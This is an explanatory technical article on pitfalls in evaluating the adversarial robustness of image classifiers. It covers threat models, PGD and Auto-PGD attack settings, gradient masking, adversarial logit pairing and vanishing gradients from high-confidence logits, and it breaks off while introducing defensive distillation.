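# Common pitfalls in evaluating adversarial robustness: poor attack settings, non-differentiable components and vanishing gradients

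## What does an attack measure, and why is its failure weak evidence?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The standard examples are photographs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave to a photograph. They did this by shifting its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

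A model is robust at a given input if no change within the limit produces a wrong label. Researchers usually measure this by attacking the model with an algorithm that searches for a harmful change to each test image. They then report robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. That number depends on the search as well as on the model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the claims of only a handful of the hundreds of defences proposed by then had held up, because weak attacks so often make a vulnerable network look robust.

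### Threat models, budgets and scores

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, a claim is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

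The permitted change is usually limited to a maximum distance, called the perturbation budget ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. Real attackers are not bound by either limit. Carlini and colleagues defend these budgets anyway, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

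A white-box attack has full access to the model, including its weights and the workings of any defence. A black-box attack has access to the model's outputs at most. A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target, which often works because different networks tend to misclassify the same examples. Most robustness claims concern the white-box setting. White-box robustness implies black-box robustness, since an attacker with full access can always run a black-box attack, but the converse does not hold.

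Attacks need a finer signal than the label. A classifier computes one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, and the model errs once it drops below zero. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class $y$:

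$$L(f(x), y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{z_i - z_y}\Big).$$

The loss is close to zero when the model scores the true class far above the others, and it grows as the other classes' scores approach that of the true class. An attacker therefore tries to increase the loss.

### Why the true figure is out of reach

Carlini and colleagues give the worst-case loss as a common definition of robustness. For a model $f$ and budget ε it is

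$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The average over inputs is easy to estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand test images, but the maximum is hard to estimate. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the maximum is taken over a box with 3,072 dimensions, and the loss inside that box has many separate peaks. Random sampling is close to useless for finding it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas an attacker can steer towards one.

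Exact verification methods exist for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so a solver can in principle work through the on/off patterns of its units. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver of this kind and includes a proof that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. In the worst case, the running time of exact verification grows exponentially with network size.

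What people can do is close in on the answer from both sides. An attack that succeeds on an image proves that the image is breakable, so counting successes gives a ceiling on robust accuracy. A mathematical proof that no permitted change can flip the label gives a floor. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, already described the two approaches in these terms, and Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, write the result as an interval:

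$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \text{attack success rate}.$$

Computationally practical proof methods replace the real network with a simpler, looser description that overstates what an attacker could achieve. If even this overstated attacker fails, the image is safe. If it succeeds, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) stress in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* that the result is inconclusive, because the image may be breakable or the description may be too loose.

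The interval can be very wide. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and tested both at 8/255. The first, trained against attacks, kept 41.99% accuracy under a strong suite of attacks, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so they recorded its certified accuracy as roughly zero. The second, trained to be provable, had a ceiling of 36.69% and a floor of 35.84%, so its true figure is known to within a percentage point. However, its accuracy on unaltered images was only 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for the first. This loss of ordinary accuracy is a large part of why most robustness figures in the literature are ceilings with no useful floor.

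### How an attack searches

The workhorse is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. Despite its name it climbs the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big).$$

PGD starts from a random point $x^0$ in the ε-box around the original image, so that repeated runs explore different parts of the box. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, how the loss responds to a small increase. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient because an ℓ∞ limit lets each value change by up to ε independently of the others. If the loss were linear, the best move would be to push each value as far as allowed in the direction that increases the loss. The step size α sets how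 far each value moves per step; Mądry and colleagues used 2/255 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. After each step, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips any value that has left the box back to its edge, and implementations also clip to the valid pixel range. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. They minimised $\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$ over $\delta$, where $g$ is zero exactly when the attack has succeeded. Their preferred $g$ is the highest other logit minus the logit of $t$, or zero if that difference is negative. They searched over the constant $c$ to balance the size of the change against success.

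A classifier with two inputs can illustrate PGD. Let the logits be $z_A = 2x_1 + 0.4$ and $z_B = 3x_2$, and take the point $(0.6, 0.4)$, whose true class is A. The margin $z_A - z_B$ is $1.6 - 1.2 = 0.4$, so the classifier is right. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can choose any point with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5.

Suppose the random start is $(0.63, 0.36)$, where the margin is 0.58 and the loss is 0.44. The gradient of the loss there is about $(-0.72, 1.08)$, with signs $(-1, +1)$, so a step of α = 0.08 leads to $(0.55, 0.44)$. This point is inside the square, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The loss has risen to 0.61 and the margin has fallen to 0.18, but the label is still A. An attacker who stopped here would record this input as robust. A second step leads to $(0.47, 0.52)$, which the projection pulls back to the corner $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the margin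 is −0.1 and the classifier assigns label B.

This toy case needs no search because, for a linear classifier, the worst permitted change lowers the margin by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so the input is breakable at ε = 0.1 but safe at ε = 0.07. High-dimensional inputs are so exposed because tiny changes to hundreds of pixels add up in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues took a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error and raised the error to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. Deep networks have no such formula, so the attacker has to search step by step for a damaging change.

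Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better. But their evidence came from ordinary networks and networks they had trained against PGD, so it does not carry over to a model with an added component that distorts its gradients.

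### One success and one failure are not worth the same

The definition of robust accuracy builds the attack into the number. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularising the term, in the sense of accuracy under a PGD attack with a fixed number of steps, and notes how sensitive the result is to the attack's configuration. Mądry and colleagues' own results for one CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8/255, show the spread:

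| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD, transferred from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| 7-step PGD, transferred from a copy with the same robust training | 64.2% |
| One gradient-sign step, white-box | 56.1% |
| 7-step PGD, white-box | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD, white-box | 45.8% |

Every row tests the same model. Each figure is a correct upper bound on its robust accuracy, but only the lowest is of much interest. Someone who had tried only the first transfer attack could have reported the result accurately and still claimed that the network was nearly invulnerable. The table also doesn't show that 45.8% is the lowest accuracy an attack could reach.

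Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and 95 of them can be broken within the perturbation budget. If an attack breaks 40, the evaluator reports 60% robust accuracy, although the true figure is 5%. Anyone can verify the 40 successes by running the model on the altered images. The 60 failures consist of 5 robust images and 55 that the attack missed, and the attack's output looks the same for both. If a second attack breaks 20 of the remaining images, the upper bound on robust accuracy drops to 40%. Further attacks can lower this bound or leave it unchanged, but failed attacks never establish a lower bound.

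Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe an asymmetry in which an attacker needs only one attack to succeed, while a defender must show that none can. One adversarial example within the threat model shows that the model is not robust on that image, and enough of them refute a claimed percentage. Breaking a defence outside its stated budget may be informative, but it does not refute its designers' claims. A failed attack could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the null hypothesis for any defence should be that it is not robust, which seems the right starting point given how published defences have fared.

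### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

An attack can be weak because its user gave it too few steps or, more troublingly, because the model's gradients point it in bad directions. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) coined the term gradient masking for defences that "construct a model that does not have useful gradients". More broadly, the term covers any condition in which a model's gradients do not help find adversarial examples that exist.

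The two-input classifier shows this if it is changed to round each input to the nearest tenth before computing the logits. Rounding leaves the corner $(0.5, 0.5)$ unchanged, so the classifier still gets it wrong. But the output is now piecewise constant, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists, and PGD stays at $(0.63, 0.36)$ however many steps it takes. The attack used to succeed at this input and now fails, so the classifier is measured as robust there even though the same adversarial example still exists.

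Papernot and colleagues saw a milder version in a real network. They trained a digit classifier on examples from the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with the same method at 0.3. The attack succeeded on 10.12% of inputs when it used the network's own gradients, and on 38.54% when it used examples from a substitute model trained to imitate the network. The network's own gradients were therefore a poor guide to the inputs that would fool it. Masking can also occur outside neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with an attack that estimates gradients from outputs alone, and reports masking in one family of Laplace-kernel classifiers but not in the other models examined.

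Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design, and they distinguish three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a non-differentiable or numerically unstable operation. An attacker can often replace them with the derivative of a smooth approximation to that operation (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA). Stochastic gradients vary between runs because the defence randomises the network or its input, so the attacker averages gradients over many random draws (expectation over transformation, EOT). Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next, which makes the derivative of the whole chain too small or too large to use.

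These faults were common. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Using attacks adapted to each defence, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen.

### The defence that mostly held

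One of the two remaining defences was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The idea goes back to the first papers on the subject: generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Formally, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the worst-case loss,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big],$$

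with an attack standing in for the inner maximum. The choice of attack matters a great deal, because training can lower this loss either by removing adversarial examples or by making the attack miss them. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on single gradient-sign steps at large budgets learned to cope with those particular examples and had no robustness at all against PGD. They therefore trained on PGD examples from random starts.

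Athalye and colleagues attacked the resulting CIFAR-10 model and reduced its accuracy to 47% at a budget of 0.031, close to what its designers had reported. They concluded that their experiments did not invalidate the original claims. Four years later, Zimmermann and colleagues still counted adversarial training and its variants as the only empirical defences that had held up over time. However, *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, cites work by Li and colleagues which found that some hyperparameter settings of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, cause gradient masking and inflate the measured robustness.

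The accuracies that hold up under strong attacks are also modest. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust and ordinary classifiers. Its CIFAR-10 models have 82% to 94% accuracy on unaltered images, but 27% to 64% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks.

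## Which attack settings make a vulnerable model look robust?

Poor settings are a more ordinary reason than masked gradients for an attack to miss adversarial examples that exist. In PGD, a bad choice for any one of five settings can cause this: the number of steps, the step size, the starting point, the number of restarts, and whether to aim for any wrong label or a particular one.

### How far the search can travel

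Each PGD step changes a pixel value by at most α, so T steps change it by at most Tα. Ten steps of 0.5/255 from the original image can therefore change a pixel value by at most 5/255, even if the reported budget is 8/255. The attack never reaches the edge of the permitted box, where the most damaging change often lies, as it did for the two-input classifier.

With a random start, a value can begin at one end of its allowed range when the most damaging position is at the other end, 16/255 away. Seven steps of 2/255, the setting Mądry and colleagues used, cover only 14/255. On average, one value in eight therefore starts too far from its best position to reach it, even if its gradient never changes sign. With ten steps of 0.5/255, the proportion is eleven in sixteen. The missing 2/255 probably explains only part of the seven-step attack's four-point shortfall against twenty steps, since gradients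 do change sign along the way and an attack needs extra steps to compensate.

A common convention sets the step size α to 2.5ε/T, so that T steps can cover a total distance of 2.5ε, more than the box's width of 2ε. *The Shape of Events* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses this rule with ten steps and a single start, and all its models collapse at budgets above 1/255. That finding holds even if the attack was weak, because any successful attack shows that a model is vulnerable. Differences between the models at smaller budgets are less certain, since ten steps from one start may not have converged equally well on each.

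If the step size α is set to ε/T, the perturbation budget divided by the number of steps, a value that starts at its original position can reach the edge of the allowed range only if every step moves it in the same direction. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) follows up an odd result on cybersecurity classifiers, where ten-step PGD was weaker than a single gradient-sign step. The paper traced this to the step size by rerunning the ten steps at five sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. PGD grew stronger with every increase and overtook the single step from about 0.05. The paper still recommends ε/T for future work.

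Steps can also be too long. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, includes a ten-step attack at three step sizes. At a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded 64.8% of the time with steps of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), 57.6% with 0.03 and 40.1% with 0.05. At 16/255, the best step size was 0.03, with 78.7%. These results are consistent with how far the attack can move, since ten steps of 0.01 cover 25.5/255, which is enough to cross the range of allowed changes to a pixel at the smaller budget (16/255 wide) but not at the larger one (32/255 wide). These were transfer attacks, so the figures also depend on how well the examples carried over to a new detector, but a step size tuned at one budget would still have made the attack weaker than necessary at the other.

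### When more steps stop helping

Long steps weaken an attack because they can overshoot the point where the loss peaks. Suppose PGD has pushed every pixel value but one to the edge of the box, and the loss peaks when the last value is at +3/255. With steps of 8/255 from zero, that value alternates between 8/255 and 0. With steps of 2/255, it still ends up alternating, but between 2/255 and 4/255, which are both closer to the peak.

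Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD often gets stuck in a loop on images it cannot break. Plain PGD has no memory, so once it returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same path forever. They stop the attack at the first repeated point, which cuts computation by up to 96% on some models without changing the measured accuracy. They also found that most breakable images break quickly. The median was three steps for an ordinary ImageNet network, although some images on defended models took thousands.

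Carlini and colleagues advise plotting attack success against the number of steps and adding steps until the curve levels off. For white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect this within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255. A level curve may mean that there are no more adversarial examples to find, or that the attack is looping on the remaining images. A different step size or starting point may succeed on some of those images.

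The extreme case that Carlini and colleagues cite, in which the attack needed a million iterations, comes from Qian and Wegman's *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018). They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, on Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits. The network's accuracy fell from 91.7% after 100 iterations to 51.5% after 1,000, 16.0% after 10,000, 9.8% after 100,000 and 7.6% after a million. These figures do not refute Mądry and colleagues' claims, because they had trained the network against ℓ∞ changes.

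The number of attack steps can change which network looks more robust. Qian and Wegman designed networks in which a small input change can have only a limited effect on the output. The better of these scored 24.4% after 1,000 steps, less than half the older network's score. After a million steps it still scored 24.4%, while the older network had fallen far below that.

### Adversarial logit pairing

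The best-known defence to fall to a longer search is adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. It trains a network to produce similar logits for an image and for an adversarial version of it. The training loss is

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta^*)\big),$$

where $\delta^*$ is the change that an attack found, $D$ measures the distance between the two sets of logits and λ sets the weight of the second term. On ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255 and under targeted attack, Kannan and colleagues claimed 27.9% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training.

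Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, raised the number of PGD steps in the defence's evaluation code from the default 20 to 100, and accuracy dropped markedly. Their own targeted PGD attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model predict the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

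Plots of the loss around test images suggested why 20 steps had been too few. The defence sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the loss surface bumpier. The attack needed more steps to raise the loss than on an ordinary network, but it eventually succeeded. However, Engstrom and colleagues tested the models that Kannan and colleagues had released, and Kannan and colleagues replied that the published figures came from other, unreleased models.

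Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested a different released model, for a smaller version of ImageNet, and networks they trained themselves. Some of these used logit squeezing, a related method that penalises large logits and needs less computation than the original defence. The table shows accuracy under three versions of PGD. On the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the budget was 76.5 for the digits and 16 for the other two datasets.

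| Data and defence | Few short steps, one start | Many longer steps, one start | The same, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
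| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

The weakest attack used 40 steps of 2.55 on the digits and 10 steps of 2 elsewhere, so it couldn't cross the whole box in either case. The stronger ones used 200 steps of 50 and 400 steps of 4. Because the number of steps and the step size changed together, the table doesn't show how much of the drop came from each.

Weak attack settings inflate the measured robustness of some defences far more than that of others. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing did much better than adversarial training under the ten-step attack but worse under the strongest attack. The same happened on Tiny ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues found that adversarial logit pairing sometimes did slightly better than adversarial training on the digits and CIFAR-10, even under their strongest attack, but they could not tell whether this was real robustness or more distortion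 of the loss.

Stronger attacks sometimes leave a robustness ranking unchanged. Researchers had disagreed about whether networks with very many parameters are more robust than small ones, and nobody had checked whether the PGD attacks used in the comparisons had worked. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a standard attack suite and an automated check for known failures, and found that the larger networks were still more robust.

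### Starting points and restarts

The last two columns of the table differ only in the number of random starts, which in the last column is 10,000 for the digits and 100 for the other datasets. On the digits, this change lowered logit squeezing from 39.0% to 5.0%.

A search that always starts from the original image depends heavily on the gradient at that point, where a defence such as adversarial logit pairing may have flattened or distorted the loss. A random start moves the search away from that point. According to Carlini and colleagues, random offsets can also reduce the change an attack needs to make to the image by about 10%, and earlier work had found that using at least ten starting points was effective.

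Whether ten is enough depends on the model. If one random start breaks an image with probability $p$, then $r$ independent starts break it with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^r.$$

If $p = 0.3$, at least one of ten starts succeeds 97% of the time. If $p = 0.001$, that falls to 1%, while 10,000 starts are practically certain to include a success. Mosbach and colleagues found images where success is rare in this way. They recorded the final loss from 10,000 starts on individual images of digits and marked the loss at which the true class's probability falls below 10%. With ten classes, some other class must then be more likely, so the model misclassifies the image. On some images, the loss reached that level only from a good starting point.

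An evaluator can check whether an attack used enough starts by plotting success against the number of starts and looking at the spread of the final losses. If the losses cluster tightly, as they did for Mądry and colleagues, one more start is unlikely to change much. A long tail of rare high losses suggests that more starts would break more images.

With a fixed compute budget, more restarts mean fewer steps per run. On a CIFAR-10 network, Qian and Wegman measured 9.0% accuracy after one run of 10,000 iterations and 8.7% after ten runs of 1,000. The difference is small but consistent with the loops.

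### Any wrong label, or a particular one

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because only one label counts as success. Withstanding attacks towards a randomly chosen label is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding untargeted attacks. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that the robustness claims for adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet covered only attacks towards randomly chosen labels.

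A targeted attack can still be the stronger test. An untargeted attack usually lowers the model's confidence in the true class, while a targeted attack raises its confidence in another class, so the two searches can end at different inputs. Targeting each wrong class in turn also makes the search try several directions, including some that an untargeted attack would never take.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared five untargeted runs with nine targeted ones, each aimed at one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 cases. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 46.0% under the untargeted runs and 44.3% under the targeted ones, but for another defence it dropped from 48.4% to 35.9%.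 Nine runs use more computation than five, which may account for some of the difference. On handwritten digits, the targeted runs were usually slightly less effective. It is sensible to run both and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

### How much tuning matters

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) measured how much attacks weaken when run with fewer settings and repetitions. As a baseline, they ran each attack on every image with eight settings and five repetitions of 1,000 steps, and kept the best result. Using one well-chosen setting instead of eight reduced the attack's performance by about 4%. Also cutting the repetitions from five to one brought the total loss to between 15% and 19%. Once the setting is about right, repetitions seem to matter more than further tuning.

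A badly wrong setting can make an attack much weaker. When the learning rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which acts as its step size, was off by a factor of ten, the attack lost almost half its performance. Larger errors made it fail completely. PGD was less sensitive, but it too became much weaker when its steps were too small. Using the same learning rate for all the models reduced the Carlini–Wagner attack's performance by a further 16%, so a value copied from an earlier paper may work poorly on a new defence.

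Even a well-tuned attack can overestimate robustness. Brendel and colleagues built an attack that starts from an image the model already misclassifies and follows the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original image. On an undefended ImageNet network, this attack reduced accuracy to 37.0%, while well-tuned PGD with the same budget reduced it to 51.0%.

### Auto-PGD: choosing the step size automatically

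No fixed step size suits every model, so Croce and Hein wrote a version of PGD that adjusts its own. Auto-PGD starts with long steps to explore the box and shortens them when progress stalls. The user fixes a total number of steps, and the algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Set the step size to 2ε, enough to carry any value across the whole box in one move.
2. Take PGD steps with some momentum, so that each move combines 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move. Remember the point with the highest loss so far.
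3. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it also if the last checkpoint left the step size alone and the highest loss has not improved since.
4. After halving, return to the best point and continue from there. Otherwise carry on from the current point.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and halves at step 22 if fewer than 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. If the step size halves at every checkpoint, it reaches 1/255 at step 70.

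The second halving condition guards against loops, because a search that repeatedly rises three times and then drops back once would pass the 75% test indefinitely without making progress.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On average, it left 54.0% accuracy, only slightly below the 54.8% left by the fixed-step version that was most often the best. On individual models, though, step size could make a large difference. The table shows the accuracy that plain PGD left at three step sizes on four CIFAR-10 models, with Auto-PGD for comparison.

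| Defence | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 44.6% |
| "Free" adversarial training, a cheaper variant | 44.5% | 45.6% | 48.8% | 43.3% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Feature scattering | 67.4% | 66.8% | 57.3% | 62.0% |

Even the shortest steps could cross the box five times, so reach is not the problem here. The best step size for the third defence is the worst for the first two, and an evaluator could not have known that in advance. On the last defence, steps of 2ε beat Auto-PGD by almost five points. Croce and Hein suspect that such models distort the loss so badly that large jumps, which amount to a partly informed random search, work better than careful gradient ascent.

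Doldo and colleagues found that Auto-PGD often did no better than fixed-step PGD and sometimes did worse. They tested models that others had trained to be robust, and Croce and Hein also found little difference between Auto-PGD and a sensible fixed step size on models with ordinary adversarial training. Auto-PGD's automatic step-size rule is useful mainly on unfamiliar defences, where nobody knows what step size is sensible.

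Auto-PGD sets the step size and its schedule automatically. The user must still choose the number of steps, the number of restarts, the attack's goal and the loss. Croce and Hein offer an alternative loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. Checking for convergence also takes more work, because the timing of the checkpoints depends on the total number of steps. The first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run differ from a 100-step run, so each point on the convergence curve needs a new attack. The step-size rule also works well only when the gradients carry useful information.

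### What the path of an attack reveals

Most evaluations record only the attack's final result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, an August 2026 study of a small clothing-image classifier, records all 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 images per model, tracking the loss, the similarity between successive gradients, and whether the label has changed yet. It compares an ordinary model with two adversarially trained ones, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

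The paper's main conclusion is that loss curves and gradient similarity do not show how robust a model is, while the step at which each image first fails separates the models better. Part of the evidence is weaker than it looks because the paper compares losses at a budget of 0.1 with accuracies at a budget of 0.2. The two trained models had similar average final losses, 0.39 and 0.44, but very different accuracies, 8.4% and 68.2%. At a budget of 0.1, their accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect similar loss curves.

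The result for gradient similarity is better supported. At the first step, similarity averaged 0.76 for one model and 0.20 for the other, although the two were almost equally robust at that budget. A steady gradient is therefore poor evidence for or against robustness.

The failure times help in choosing the number of steps. The ordinary model failed almost entirely at the first step, so a longer attack added nothing. On the model trained at 0.1, some images failed only after many steps. If images are still failing near the end of a run, the attack needs more steps, even when the average loss looks flat.

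### Why a limit on computation is not a defence

Some defences, such as adversarial logit pairing, slow attacks down. Carlini and colleagues argue against counting this delay as protection, because there are few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 steps but not 1,000. Computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, so an attack with 1,000 steps takes 50 times as much as one with 20. But running 1,000 steps on one image takes only about as much computation as training on four batches of 256 images.

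Doldo and colleagues calculate that running 1,000 attack steps on the whole ImageNet test set takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training on the full dataset. That explains why researchers limit the number of steps, but an attacker who needs only one misclassified image can run as many steps with far less computation.

A stated threat model can include a cap on queries to a remote service, because the operator can enforce the cap and black-box attacks often need more than 100,000 queries. The cap offers no protection once the attacker has the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can still try a transfer attack, which sends the service only the finished image.

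## Why do gradients vanish, and how can an attack recover them?

An attack with well-chosen settings still needs a gradient to follow. On some models the gradient is zero, or so small that the computer rounds it to zero, even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. One cause is a very confident prediction, around which the loss is almost flat. Another is a defence that runs a long computation on the image before classifying it, so that the derivative shrinks, explodes or is lost during backpropagation to the pixels.

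### How confidence flattens the loss

In terms of the softmax probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

To differentiate this with respect to a logit $z_i$, take the two terms in turn. The first contributes −1 if $i$ is the true class and nothing otherwise. The second contributes $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$ again. The result is the softmax probability minus the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

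$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y], \qquad \nabla_x L = \sum_i \big(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]\big)\, \nabla_x z_i.$$

With only two classes and a margin $m$, the wrong class has probability $1/(1+e^m)$, and the gradient simplifies to

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\, \nabla_x m.$$

The gradient always points in the direction that lowers the margin $m$ fastest, but its length shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$. In exact arithmetic, this shrinking would not affect PGD under an ℓ∞ budget, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, which stay the same as the gradient shrinks. In practice, rounding makes small gradients a problem. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, and the smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$.

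| Margin | Wrong-class term, $p_i$ | True-class term, $p_y - 1$ | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | Both terms |
| 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0 | The wrong-class term only |
| 110 | 0 (exact value $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$) | 0 | Nothing |

At a margin of 20, the true class has a probability of $1 - 2.1 \times 10^{-9}$. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is 1, so subtracting 1 leaves zero. This rounding to 1 starts at a margin of about 17. The wrong-class term stays nonzero up to a margin of about 104, because floating-point numbers are much closer together near 0 than near 1.

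Suppose someone multiplies both logits of the two-input classifier by 100. The predicted labels stay the same, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before, but the margin at the starting point $(0.63, 0.36)$ rises from 0.58 to 58. The true-class term of the gradient rounds to zero. Only that term depends on $x_1$, so PGD moves only $x_2$ for two steps, until the margin has fallen to 16 and the term is nonzero again. PGD reaches the corner $(0.5, 0.5)$ after four steps instead of two. If the factor is 200, the starting margin is 116, every term is zero, and PGD never moves.

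### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early and influential defence by Papernot and colleagues, produced margins of this size. It trains a first network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature. It then trains a second network with the same architecture and temperature, using the first network's outputs as labels. The second network runs at a temperature of 1 after training.

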